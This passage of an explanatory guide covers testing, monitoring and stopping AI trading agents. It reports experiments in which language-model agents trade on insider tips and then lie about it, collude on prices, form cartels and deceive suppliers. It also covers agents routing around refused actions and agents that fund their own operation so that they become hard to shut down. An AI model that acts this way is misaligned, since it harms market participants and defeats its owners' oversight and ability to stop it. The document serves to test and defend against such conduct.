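In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all released before 2026. The agent saw both a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip about an imminent merger. The researchers combined four sets of instructions (ethical, neutral, profit-maximizing and ruthless) with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the firm's survival or a high risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs with single agents and another 14,000 with teams.

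Each team had three agents. One gathered information, the next recommended a strategy, and the last made the trade and reported to the manager.

| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% of runs | 68.2% of runs |
| Concealed the tip in the report, after trading on it | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the false account under questioning, after a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
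| Did all three | 31.0% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

An agent that made the trade almost always hid the reason. In one run, the manager asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had known about the merger. The model planned a denial in its private reasoning, then attributed the trade to "market trends and technical indicators" in its reply. Asking an agent why it traded is therefore a poor way to detect insider dealing.

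Teams traded on the tip most often when the firm's survival was at stake, doing so in 95.6% of runs, compared with 41.5% for single agents. Ethical instructions reduced misconduct much less in teams than in single agents. With these instructions and the firm's survival at stake, the share of runs that ended in a sustained lie was 71 percentage points higher for teams. With ruthless instructions, the gap was 19 points, because single agents also lied often.

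The team result may depend partly on the agents' job descriptions. The first agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private signals, which could have made the tip look like ordinary input by the time it reached the agent that placed the order. Splitting work between agents can still improve security, for example when the agent that reads web pages has no payment tool. But an owner should test the whole team, since a model that behaves well alone may not behave well as the last agent in a team.

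Onyame and colleagues gave the models extra training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and the share of team runs with a sustained lie fell from 62% to 30%. In a further stage, a smaller model that had already had this training guided each model's own answers word by word. That reduced the share to 15% for teams and 6% for single agents. Both rates are still far too high for an agent with real money, and customers who rent a closed model can't retrain it this way.

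These percentages aren't forecasts for a real account, because every run contained a tip and most trading days don't. Another language model classified the results and may have made some errors. The experiment also doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would behave in the same scenario.

### Collusion between simpler learning programs

Research on algorithmic collusion began with programs much simpler than language models. Many use Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of how much each one earns in the long run. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) studied Q-learning programs as speculators in a simulated securities market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises their finding that the programs can sustain profits above the competitive level.

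Speculators collude by trading less than they would if they were competing. Suppose two traders both know that a $100 share is worth $110. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Purchases | Final price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete and buy 333 shares | $106.67 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| Both hold back and buy 250 shares | $105.00 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
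| A buys 375 shares, B buys 250 | $106.25 | $1,406 | $938 |

If both traders hold back, A could earn an extra $156 by buying more. But if a similar opportunity comes up every day and B responds by competing for the next two days, A loses $139 on each of those days and ends up worse off. Both traders can therefore profit from restraint without exchanging a message. The people who sell to them get $105 a share instead of $106.67.

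Simple learning programs can reach high profits in at least two ways. The first is this kind of punishment. In an earlier study of Q-learning programs that set shop prices, when one program cut its price, the other charged low prices for several periods, and then prices gradually recovered. In the second, the learning rule itself leaves the programs stuck at high prices, without any planned punishment.

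Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second kind in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They tested seven simple learners in pairs, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. One learner, UCB, favours whichever price might still turn out best and doesn't plan for how its rival will react later. Two copies of UCB nevertheless kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. But 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended at competitive prices after ten million periods.

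Simple learning programs are also slow. In pairings where neither program learned from its rival's prices, prices took a median of 600,000 periods to settle at the competitive level. At one decision every five minutes, that would be nearly six years. Fish and colleagues add that competitors can easily exploit such programs. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's result is therefore better evidence that programs can collude without sending messages than that they commonly do so on today's exchanges. In 2025, ESMA had no data suggesting that AI bots were already manipulating markets, according to UNN's *Manipulation in financial markets*.

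### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues tested whether language models, which don't need years of practice, also keep prices high. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. Each received both firms' earlier prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next decision. The agents couldn't message each other and weren't told that the rival was a computer. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, and nothing in the instructions suggested cooperating.

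In this simulated market, a product that costs $1 to supply would sell for about $1.47 under competition, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92. The agents ended up pricing above the competitive level under both prompts in the main experiment. One prompt included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, and the other repeated an instruction not to do anything to reduce profits. Neither would look suspicious to a compliance officer, but the second led to higher prices than the first and to combined profits close to those of a monopoly.

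A possible reason is that the agents wanted to avoid a price war. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned one, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence, such as a warning against drastic price cuts. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did and keep them lower for several periods, much like the punishment in the example with two traders.

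The main results date from December 2023 and January 2024, but Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. They also found similar results in auctions. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), a related experiment, found that language models choosing how much of several goods to sell divided the market between themselves.

High prices aren't inevitable, however. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high when they saw the full list of past prices and set a new price every period. But prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents competing with one another each received a summary of their own past profits and chose a mix of prices once every 25 periods. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Checking only the model and the prompt would miss the effect of these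 differences, which is a good reason to test the agent with the same operating layer it will use in the market.

The results apply best to markets with very few traders, such as the market for a small token where two agents post nearly all the quotes. The spread then works like a shop's price, and both agents earn more if neither narrows it. In a heavily traded share, other market makers would quickly undercut them. None of these pricing experiments took place on a securities exchange, so they can't show how often trading agents would collude on one.

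### Cartels among vending machines

Language models that can message each other sometimes collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models as business managers, runs *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The benchmark ranks models by their final bank balance and doesn't deduct anything for misconduct. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

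In the Vending-Bench Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and celebrated when the price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the Arena. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

A month later, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify its rival.

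Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up the products.

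The most recent results are better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, none of the three models colluded. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three gave suppliers false information. In one email, Opus 5.5 understated the prices it had paid a previous distributor by about 21%. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, which the larger GPT-6 Astra had never done. An owner can't assume that a new version is safe because the old one was, or that a model which avoids one kind of misconduct will avoid another.

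The vending machine test resembles stock trading less than the simulated trading firm does. The models had to find suppliers and handle refunds, and the management accepted complaints but never acted on them. The results still apply to any trading agent that can message other agents, because a proposal to keep prices high works the same way for any product. An agent that doesn't need to contact other traders shouldn't have a tool for it.

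### Building a test for a trading agent

An owner or broker can run similar tests before giving an agent real money. All the tests should use a simulated market, because a spoofing order on a real exchange can mislead real traders even during a test.

Each scenario needs a lawful way to make money. If the only profitable choice is illegal, the test can't distinguish an agent that prefers to cheat from one that would trade on any information rather than report no profit. Onyame and colleagues' scenario has this weakness, since the public recommendation was to hold.

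| Misconduct | Tempting situation | Lawful way to profit | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider dealing | A colleague's message reveals a merger | Another share looks cheap on public figures | The agent buys shares in the merging company, or options on them |
| Spoofing | The agent must sell 1,000 shares to programs that react to large orders | Sell gradually with limit orders | It repeatedly posts large bids and cancels them after selling |
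| Tacit collusion | Two copies quote the same rarely traded token | Narrow the spread and win more trades | Spreads stay well above those of competing fixed-rule programs |
| Price-fixing | The same market, with a message tool | The same | The agent proposes or accepts a minimum spread |

The tester should run each scenario with the exact prompt, tools and settings that the agent will use. Other versions of the scenario can add pressure, such as a recent loss, a threat to shut down the fund or a manager who demands a profit by Friday. They can also change the chance of getting caught or add a sentence that forbids illegal trades. If that sentence greatly reduces illegal trades, the owner should keep it in the prompt, but shouldn't rely on it under pressures that the test didn't include.

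Tests with several copies of the model matter even if the owner plans to run only one agent, because other customers may use the same model. Some runs should pair copies with each other, and others should pair the agent with a different model. If the real system is a team of agents, the tip should enter where it would in practice, such as through the agent that reads messages.

Testers should use the order log, not the agent's explanation, to decide whether a violation occurred. To test for insider dealing, they can run each scenario with and without the tip. If the agent buys the merging company's shares in 60% of runs with the tip and 5% without it, the tip accounts for most of the purchases, and a report that cites only public data for a purchase made with the tip is probably false.

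Shkolnikov suggests asking both the agents that used the tip and those that didn't whether they used it. A model that is merely unreliable will make false statements in both cases, while one that conceals its trades will make them mostly when the truth would incriminate it.

An automated judge can sort thousands of reports, but a person should read every apparent violation and a sample of all the reports. To identify spoofing, the person should look for a pattern across many orders, because a single cancelled bid has many innocent explanations.

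### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent breaks the rules with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, this gives 0.0099, or about 1%. An agent that breaks the rules in 1% of tempting situations would still have a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. For large n, the result is close to 3/n.

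| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the latest Vending-Bench Arena results, which come from only four games. Even with no cartel in any of them, the true rate could be as high as about one game in two. The thirty refusals by Opus 5.5 make such a high rate less likely, but many came from the same few simulations, so they aren't thirty independent tests.

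Whether a 1% violation rate is acceptable depends on how often the agent could profit by breaking a rule. With ten such opportunities a year, the chance of at least one violation that year is about 10%. With one every day, it is 97%. A single violation in 300 test runs would raise the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%, but the owner should first find out what caused it. After changing the prompt or the tools, the tester needs a new set of runs, preferably with new scenarios, because a fix may work only in the scenario where the violation occurred.

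The runs also have to be independent. Three copies of the model that trade in the same simulated market count as one result. If the software always picks the model's most likely answer, 300 repetitions of one prompt may be nearly identical and provide little more information than one. The runs also have to cover each type of violation being tested, because even 300 varied runs about mergers don't test for spoofing.

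Testing is rarely too expensive. Barton and colleagues recorded costs of 2 to 49 cents per decision, so 300 runs of one decision each would cost between $6 and $147. Tests in which agents trade for hundreds of periods cost far more, so owners may have to accept a looser bound for collusion.

### Whether the agent is only playing a role

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that the insider-trading scenario effectively tells the model to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona. The model may believe that it is deceiving a manager, or that its real user wants a story about a deceptive trader. Shkolnikov similarly argues that the experiment can't show that GPT-4 developed its own aim to deceive, because it supplied both the role and the goal.

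He also warns against inferring a motive from the output alone. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and then deny it, without any motive for doing so. GPT-4's words in the 2023 experiment were sampled partly at random, so some of its false statements may have been unlikely outputs.

These are good arguments against claims about what a model wants, but they matter much less for supervising a trading agent, which also gets its role and profit goal from a prompt. An illegal order reaches the broker even if the model placed it because it was playing an investment manager, and Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do practical harm. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. Less random sampling might help with occasional slips, but it won't help if the false answer is the model's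 most likely answer.

Researchers design these artificial scenarios to be tempting, so a 35% violation rate in one of them doesn't mean that 35% of an agent's real trades would be illegal. It does show that the model's training doesn't reliably prevent violations when the agent has inside information.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in a real market. It might break rules because the money isn't real, or follow them because someone may be checking. According to Inc. Russia, the Vending-Bench researchers acknowledged that the models in the July Arena recognised that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' cofounder Lukas Petersson replied that people can generally tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models reliably can.

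His reply is a reason to take violations seriously, but not a reason to trust clean results. The published results don't show whether Opus 5.5 rejected collusion because Anthropic improved its training or because it recognised a well-known benchmark.

Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognize by using the agent's normal software, account format and tool names, with recorded market data too recent to be in the model's training text. They can also place the tip among hundreds of routine messages. Afterward, they can compare runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If violations are much more common in the second group, the overall rate understates how often the model would break rules in real trading. This comparison is imperfect because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

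The owner can also keep inside information away from the agent. An agent that trades on public prices and news doesn't need access to the owner's work email, where a real merger might come up. Without that access, the agent can't trade on information in the emails, even if it would have failed the test.

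## Watching a running agent and stopping it

Even 300 clean test runs can't rule out a rare mistake, and the market may change after the tests end, so someone has to watch a running agent and be able to stop it. This is hardest when the owner is asleep or at work. An agent that trades every five minutes makes 96 trades in eight hours.

### Four ways to supervise trades

The owner can approve every trade, approve only large ones, receive an alert after each trade, or review the results from time to time. The table shows each method applied to the agent that trades every five minutes.

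| Oversight | What the owner receives in eight hours | Trades before the owner can step in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every trade | 96 requests | None | Orders wait while the owner is away, and the owner may approve them without reading |
| Approval above a threshold | Requests for large trades only | Up to 96 small ones | Small trades add up |
| Alert after each trade | 96 alerts | 2 or 3 if the owner reacts within ten minutes, 96 if the owner is asleep | The trade has already happened |
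| Review once a day | At most one report | Up to 288 | The owner discovers losses late |

Approving every trade takes a lot of time. At one minute per request, 96 requests would take more than an hour and a half. Unanswered requests should expire after a few minutes. Otherwise, an owner who approves overnight requests in the morning would be placing orders based on old prices.

An approval threshold of $500 per trade would still let an agent make 96 trades just below it, worth nearly $48,000 in total, without approval. At the DX event's fee of 2.3%, the fees alone would be about $1,100. The software should also require approval when the combined value of trades since the last approval reaches a set limit.

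Alerts help only if someone reads them. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, Robinhood customers get a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. But Robinhood doesn't monitor outside agents, and it warns that they may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The simplest protection for an owner who relies on alerts is to let the agent trade only when someone can respond.

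### When approval becomes a formality

Approval is a formality if the person would approve any order. The best evidence that this happens comes from programming assistants, which ask users for permission before running commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users would approve anything, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

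Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent trading every five minutes would reach 50 requests in just over four hours.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it used them to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own money is at stake. But about five in six testers missed the dangerous command even early in the session, so tiredness explains only part of the problem.

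Professional traders make the same mistake. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created a $444 billion order. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, a pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, but the trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation showing the remaining amount, about $196 billion. Later controls stopped most of that.

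Some requests also leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files, found 31 in which the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to "buy 40 shares at market" has the same problem. A better request would state that the purchase raises the holding to $4,800, or 48% of the account, and that a 10% fall would then cost $480. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in that action. For example, the tenth small purchase of a share may be a mistake only because of the previous nine.

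Asking people for approval less often should help them concentrate, but it doesn't guarantee more careful answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests may catch a malicious action that a reviewer who gets three hundred would approve. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), however, people who wrote their own permission rules saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the agent's task, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, the users had personally approved 133.

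People may pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its individual requests, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. An owner could approve a trading plan each morning that names the permitted assets, the largest position and the conditions for selling, and let ordinary software reject any order outside it. The owner would then need to give separate approval only for rare and risky steps, such as the first use of leverage or a payment to a new address.

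A firm can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally showing them an obviously bad order that the software will never send. If reviewers approve it, the firm shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. At a trading firm, that would rule out anyone whose bonus depends on the agent's profits.

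### What to record for each order

When an agent makes a bad trade, the owner needs to find out whether the cause was the model, the data or the software. This requires a record of each order, containing:

- An exact copy of the data the model received, including its notes from earlier cycles.
- The versions of the model, the prompt and the owner's settings.
- The reason the model gave, with every message from that cycle.
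- The order the software sent, with the time, a reference number and the broker's reply.
- Every fill, with its price, quantity and fee.

Barton and colleagues recommend attaching the data and version numbers to every order. They also learned to keep whole conversations after a bug made their analysis read only the last of five messages in a cycle. The model's stated reason can show which instruction it was following, but it doesn't prove why the model traded, since models in the insider-trading tests usually hid the real reason.

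The agent must not be able to edit these records. They should also cover cycles without a trade, because otherwise a crashed agent looks the same as one waiting for a better price. If several agents share an account, each needs its own label. Similarly, the EU rules under *Resilience of Trading Systems* require a trading firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

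Profit should be calculated from the fills, because an agent's own account of its profit may be wrong. Some of Barton and colleagues' agents claimed income from funding payments in a simulation that paid none. For an account that started with only cash, the calculation is:

profit = money from sales − money spent on purchases − fees + value of remaining holdings at the current bid

Suppose an agent orders 100 shares at $50, later orders them sold at $51, and reports a profit of $100. The broker's records show that it bought only 60 shares, at $50.10 each, and sold them at $50.90 each. After $2 in fees, the profit is $46. The owner should also subtract the cost of running the model.

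### Warning signs

Software can monitor these records continuously and send an alert when something unusual happens. The thresholds below are examples for an agent that makes a decision every five minutes.

| Sign | When to send an alert | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trading faster than configured | More than 12 orders in an hour | Two copies are running, or the software is resending orders |
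| Repeated failed calls | Three failures in a row | The agent doesn't know what it holds or whether its orders filled |
| Rising position size | The last 20 positions average twice the previous 20 | The agent is betting more to recover its losses |
| Reasons that cite deleted instructions | Any match with text the owner has removed | The old text is still in the agent's memory |
| Spending on new payees | The first payment to any address | An attacker has planted a false instruction |

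Failed tool calls are easy to miss. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. The error messages were inside normal-looking replies, so the monitoring software has to check what each reply contains as well as whether it arrived.

Rising position size is dangerous because losses grow quickly. An agent that starts with a $100 bet and doubles it after each total loss is down $6,300 after six straight losses, and its next bet is $6,400. A position cap would eventually stop the doubling, but an alert could reach the owner several bets earlier.

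Deleted instructions can keep influencing an agent for weeks, as happened with one DXAP agent. Clearing the agent's notes whenever the strategy changes is safer than telling the model to ignore them.

An alert is useless if nobody acts on it. At Citigroup, the desk that normally watched the firm's own trades had handed the work to another desk because of staff leave, and the second desk didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about the mistaken order. A separate monitoring team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When a private owner is asleep, the more serious warnings should automatically block new orders until morning.

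### Stopping an agent, step by step

Stopping an agent completely takes more than a kill switch, because the owner also has to deal with its positions, passwords and payment methods. A sensible order is:

1. **Block new orders.** This comes first because an agent that can still trade may replace its orders as fast as the owner cancels them. The owner should still be able to place orders that reduce a position.
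2. **Cancel open orders.** Pausing an agent may not do this. Under Robinhood's agreement, orders that it has already received from the agent stay in force. An order can also fill before the cancellation arrives, and Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order* explains that during a trading halt, it won't process cancellations of orders for fractions of a share until the halt ends. The owner should therefore check the list of open orders again afterwards. Stops that protect existing positions should usually stay in place.
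3. **Decide whether to close or hold the positions.** This needs judgement and may take time, so the remaining steps shouldn't wait for it.
4. **Revoke the agent's keys and passwords.** The owner should do this at the broker. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, a guide to software that connects agents to the broker, states that disconnecting in its app revokes access at Robinhood only where Robinhood supports it. The owner needs a separate login, or this step could lock out the owner as well.
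5. **Freeze payments.** This includes virtual cards, bank connections and wallets. If the agent is already paying strangers, this step should come first. If it holds a wallet's private key, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet.
6. **Keep the records.** The owner should copy the logs, settings and memory files before restarting or updating anything, because a restart may overwrite them.

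### Why selling everything at once can cost more

Selling everything a faulty agent bought right after stopping it can bring a poor price, because a large sale uses up the best bids and the rest has to sell for less. This happened to the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens.

Suppose an agent has left its owner with $50,000 of a thinly traded token. Selling it all immediately would lower the average sale price by 4%, or $2,000. Selling it in equal pieces over four hours would lower the average price by only 0.5%, or $250. The slower sale saves $1,750 on average, but if the token's price typically moves by 1% an hour, it also adds an uncertainty of about $580 in either direction.

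Selling $5,000 of a heavily traded share immediately may cost only a few dollars, so the owner has little reason to wait. Selling quickly also makes sense if the position is leveraged and close to liquidation, but the owner can sell just enough to make it safe and then sell the rest more slowly.

The amounts can be much larger for a firm. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes. The firm lost $48 million, or about 3.4% of what it sold.

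### A switch that works without the agent

Typing "stop trading" into a chat with the agent only adds text to the next prompt, so it isn't a kill switch. The model may misread the message or give more weight to another instruction. Even if the model responds by calling the cancellation tool, the call may fail.

Refusing an agent's requests doesn't reliably stop it either, because many agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task. One programmer interviewed for the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A trading agent that isn't allowed to buy a share might buy options on it instead.

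The switch should therefore run at the broker or on a separate machine, with its own password, and need nothing from the model. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a trading firm must be able to immediately withdraw any or all of its outstanding orders from any or all trading venues. Being able to choose which orders to withdraw matters because a firm may want to stop one agent without removing the orders that protect its other positions.

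The switch also needs a backup. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a firm's orders at its request if the firm is technically unable to do so. A private owner usually can't contact the exchange, but can keep the broker's app on a phone and the broker's emergency number somewhere other than the computer that runs the agent.

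Before using real money, the owner should test the switch with open orders in a paper account and measure how long it takes. The test should include a case where the agent's computer doesn't respond. The software should also block new orders if the monitoring program stops working, because the owner might otherwise take the lack of alerts to mean that all is well.

### Knight Capital in August 2012

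Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

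Knight had prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. A technician did not copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders for the new programme activated the old function on that server.

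Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones. It originally stopped once the full order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and didn't test Power Peg again. The server therefore kept sending orders long after the customers had received their shares, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

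The first warnings were 97 emails that Knight's system sent to staff, starting at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails named the order-routing software and included the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so an automatic block at $2 million could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

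Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Blocking new orders first would have stopped the positions from growing, even before anyone understood the fault.

An earlier incident could have prompted Knight to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce real quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 incident, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

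A language model that decides every five minutes would make only nine decisions in 45 minutes, so it couldn't send orders at Knight's pace. The software around it could, for example if it kept resending an order after losing the confirmation. Most of Knight's other failures could easily recur with a trading agent:

- An old strategy can stay in the agent's memory, just as Power Peg stayed on the server.
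- The model may repeat a purchase because the software hasn't told it that the first order filled.
- Error messages may go to a log that nobody reads.
- The owner may see a growing loss on a screen that has no connection to the order system.
- Restoring an older prompt or model in an emergency may bring back a fault that the newer version had fixed.

Mistakes by a language model can also be harder to trace, because the owner may not be able to reproduce them from the same data. It is therefore even more important to block new orders before investigating.

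## Keeping an agent from paying for its own continued operation

If every other control fails, an owner can usually still stop a trading agent by not paying its bills. Once the credit runs out, the model provider stops responding to requests, the server company shuts off the server, and the agent makes no more decisions. This works even if the owner has lost the password to the kill switch and doesn't know what went wrong.

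An agent that buys its own computing can keep running whether or not anyone still wants it to. If it wastes $100 on a useless price history, its owner loses $100, but if it spends that money on its own model and server at $3 a day, it also gets another 33 days to trade and spend. It doesn't even need to trade well, since an agent with $9,000 in its wallet could stop trading and still pay $3 a day for more than eight years.

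A wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the operator can still shut down the servers or the model. The agent becomes hard to stop only when nobody controls the accounts and machines it runs on, or when the people who control them no longer monitor it.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep running after their owners die. Some agents run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can create and store the keys to a wallet. Not even the person who launched the agent can extract those keys.

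### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources it needs and keeps operating without ongoing human involvement. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-using | Carry out long tasks with accounts, computing and money that a person supplies | End the program or revoke its passwords |
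| 2. Self-funding | Hold and spend money, and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down the machine or account it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3. Able to restart elsewhere | Rent other machines and move its keys, instructions and memory to them | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Self-modifying | Change its own strategies, tools and code when conditions change | Several companies would probably have to act together |

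These levels don't measure how closely a person supervises each trade. A Robinhood agent that trades without approval is still at level 1, because a person holds the account and pays for the model. The agents in the DX event were also at level 1, since only their owners could withdraw money.

### What the two conditions leave out

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs:

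E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value. The costs are for the model's answers (C_inf), outside tools and services (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), transaction fees (C_tx) and retrying failed attempts (C_retry). For a trading agent, R must be profit after trading losses, because selling shares for $1,000 loses $50 if they cost $1,050.

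An agent can meet this condition and still go bankrupt. Suppose its trades gain $24 or lose $16 each day with equal probability, and it costs $3 a day to run. After costs, it earns an average of $1 a day. Its chance of eventually running out of money is almost 60% if it starts with $100, but less than 1% if it starts with $1,000.

An agent can also fail to meet the condition and still run for years on savings, like the one with $9,000. Revenue from any source counts, including gifts and stolen money as well as trading profits. The condition also assumes that an agent with money can buy computing, but a host that only serves verified customers may refuse to sell it any.

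Level 3 has its own condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

A group of copies grows on average if new working copies start faster than people shut copies down. The group can still die out, because someone may remove the first few copies early. If each copy starts new ones at twice the rate at which people remove it, a group that begins with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, and a group that begins with ten has a 0.1% chance.

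That calculation treats each removal as a separate event, but one action can stop many copies at once. If ten copies use the same account with a model provider, they all stop when the provider closes it. Copies also have to share the available income. A small market that yields $20 a day can support six copies that each cost $3 a day to run, but a seventh would put the whole group at a loss.

### Truth Terminal and its human operator

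The best-known AI system with its own money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built from an open Llama model and allowed to post on X. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in July 2024 to a wallet whose address the chatbot had posted. Crypto traders later responded to the chatbot's posts by creating a memecoin called GOAT, which Truth Terminal endorsed. The price rose so much that by October the chatbot's tokens were worth over a million dollars.

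People were involved at every stage. CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* calls Ayrey the "human operator", and in it he explains that he selects among the possible continuations of the model's text. Protos reports that he has also acknowledged that the system is only semi-autonomous and that neither he nor the chatbot created GOAT. Ettinger, writing for the Daily Dot, traced the money in the wallet to donations from memecoin traders. According to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, Ayrey arranged the private sale of Truth Terminal's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, and required that the tokens be "held responsibly".

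Truth Terminal therefore shows that a chatbot can attract a lot of money through publicity. It isn't an example of an agent that paid for its own operation by trading, or that its operator could no longer stop.

### Experiments with agents that had to earn their keep

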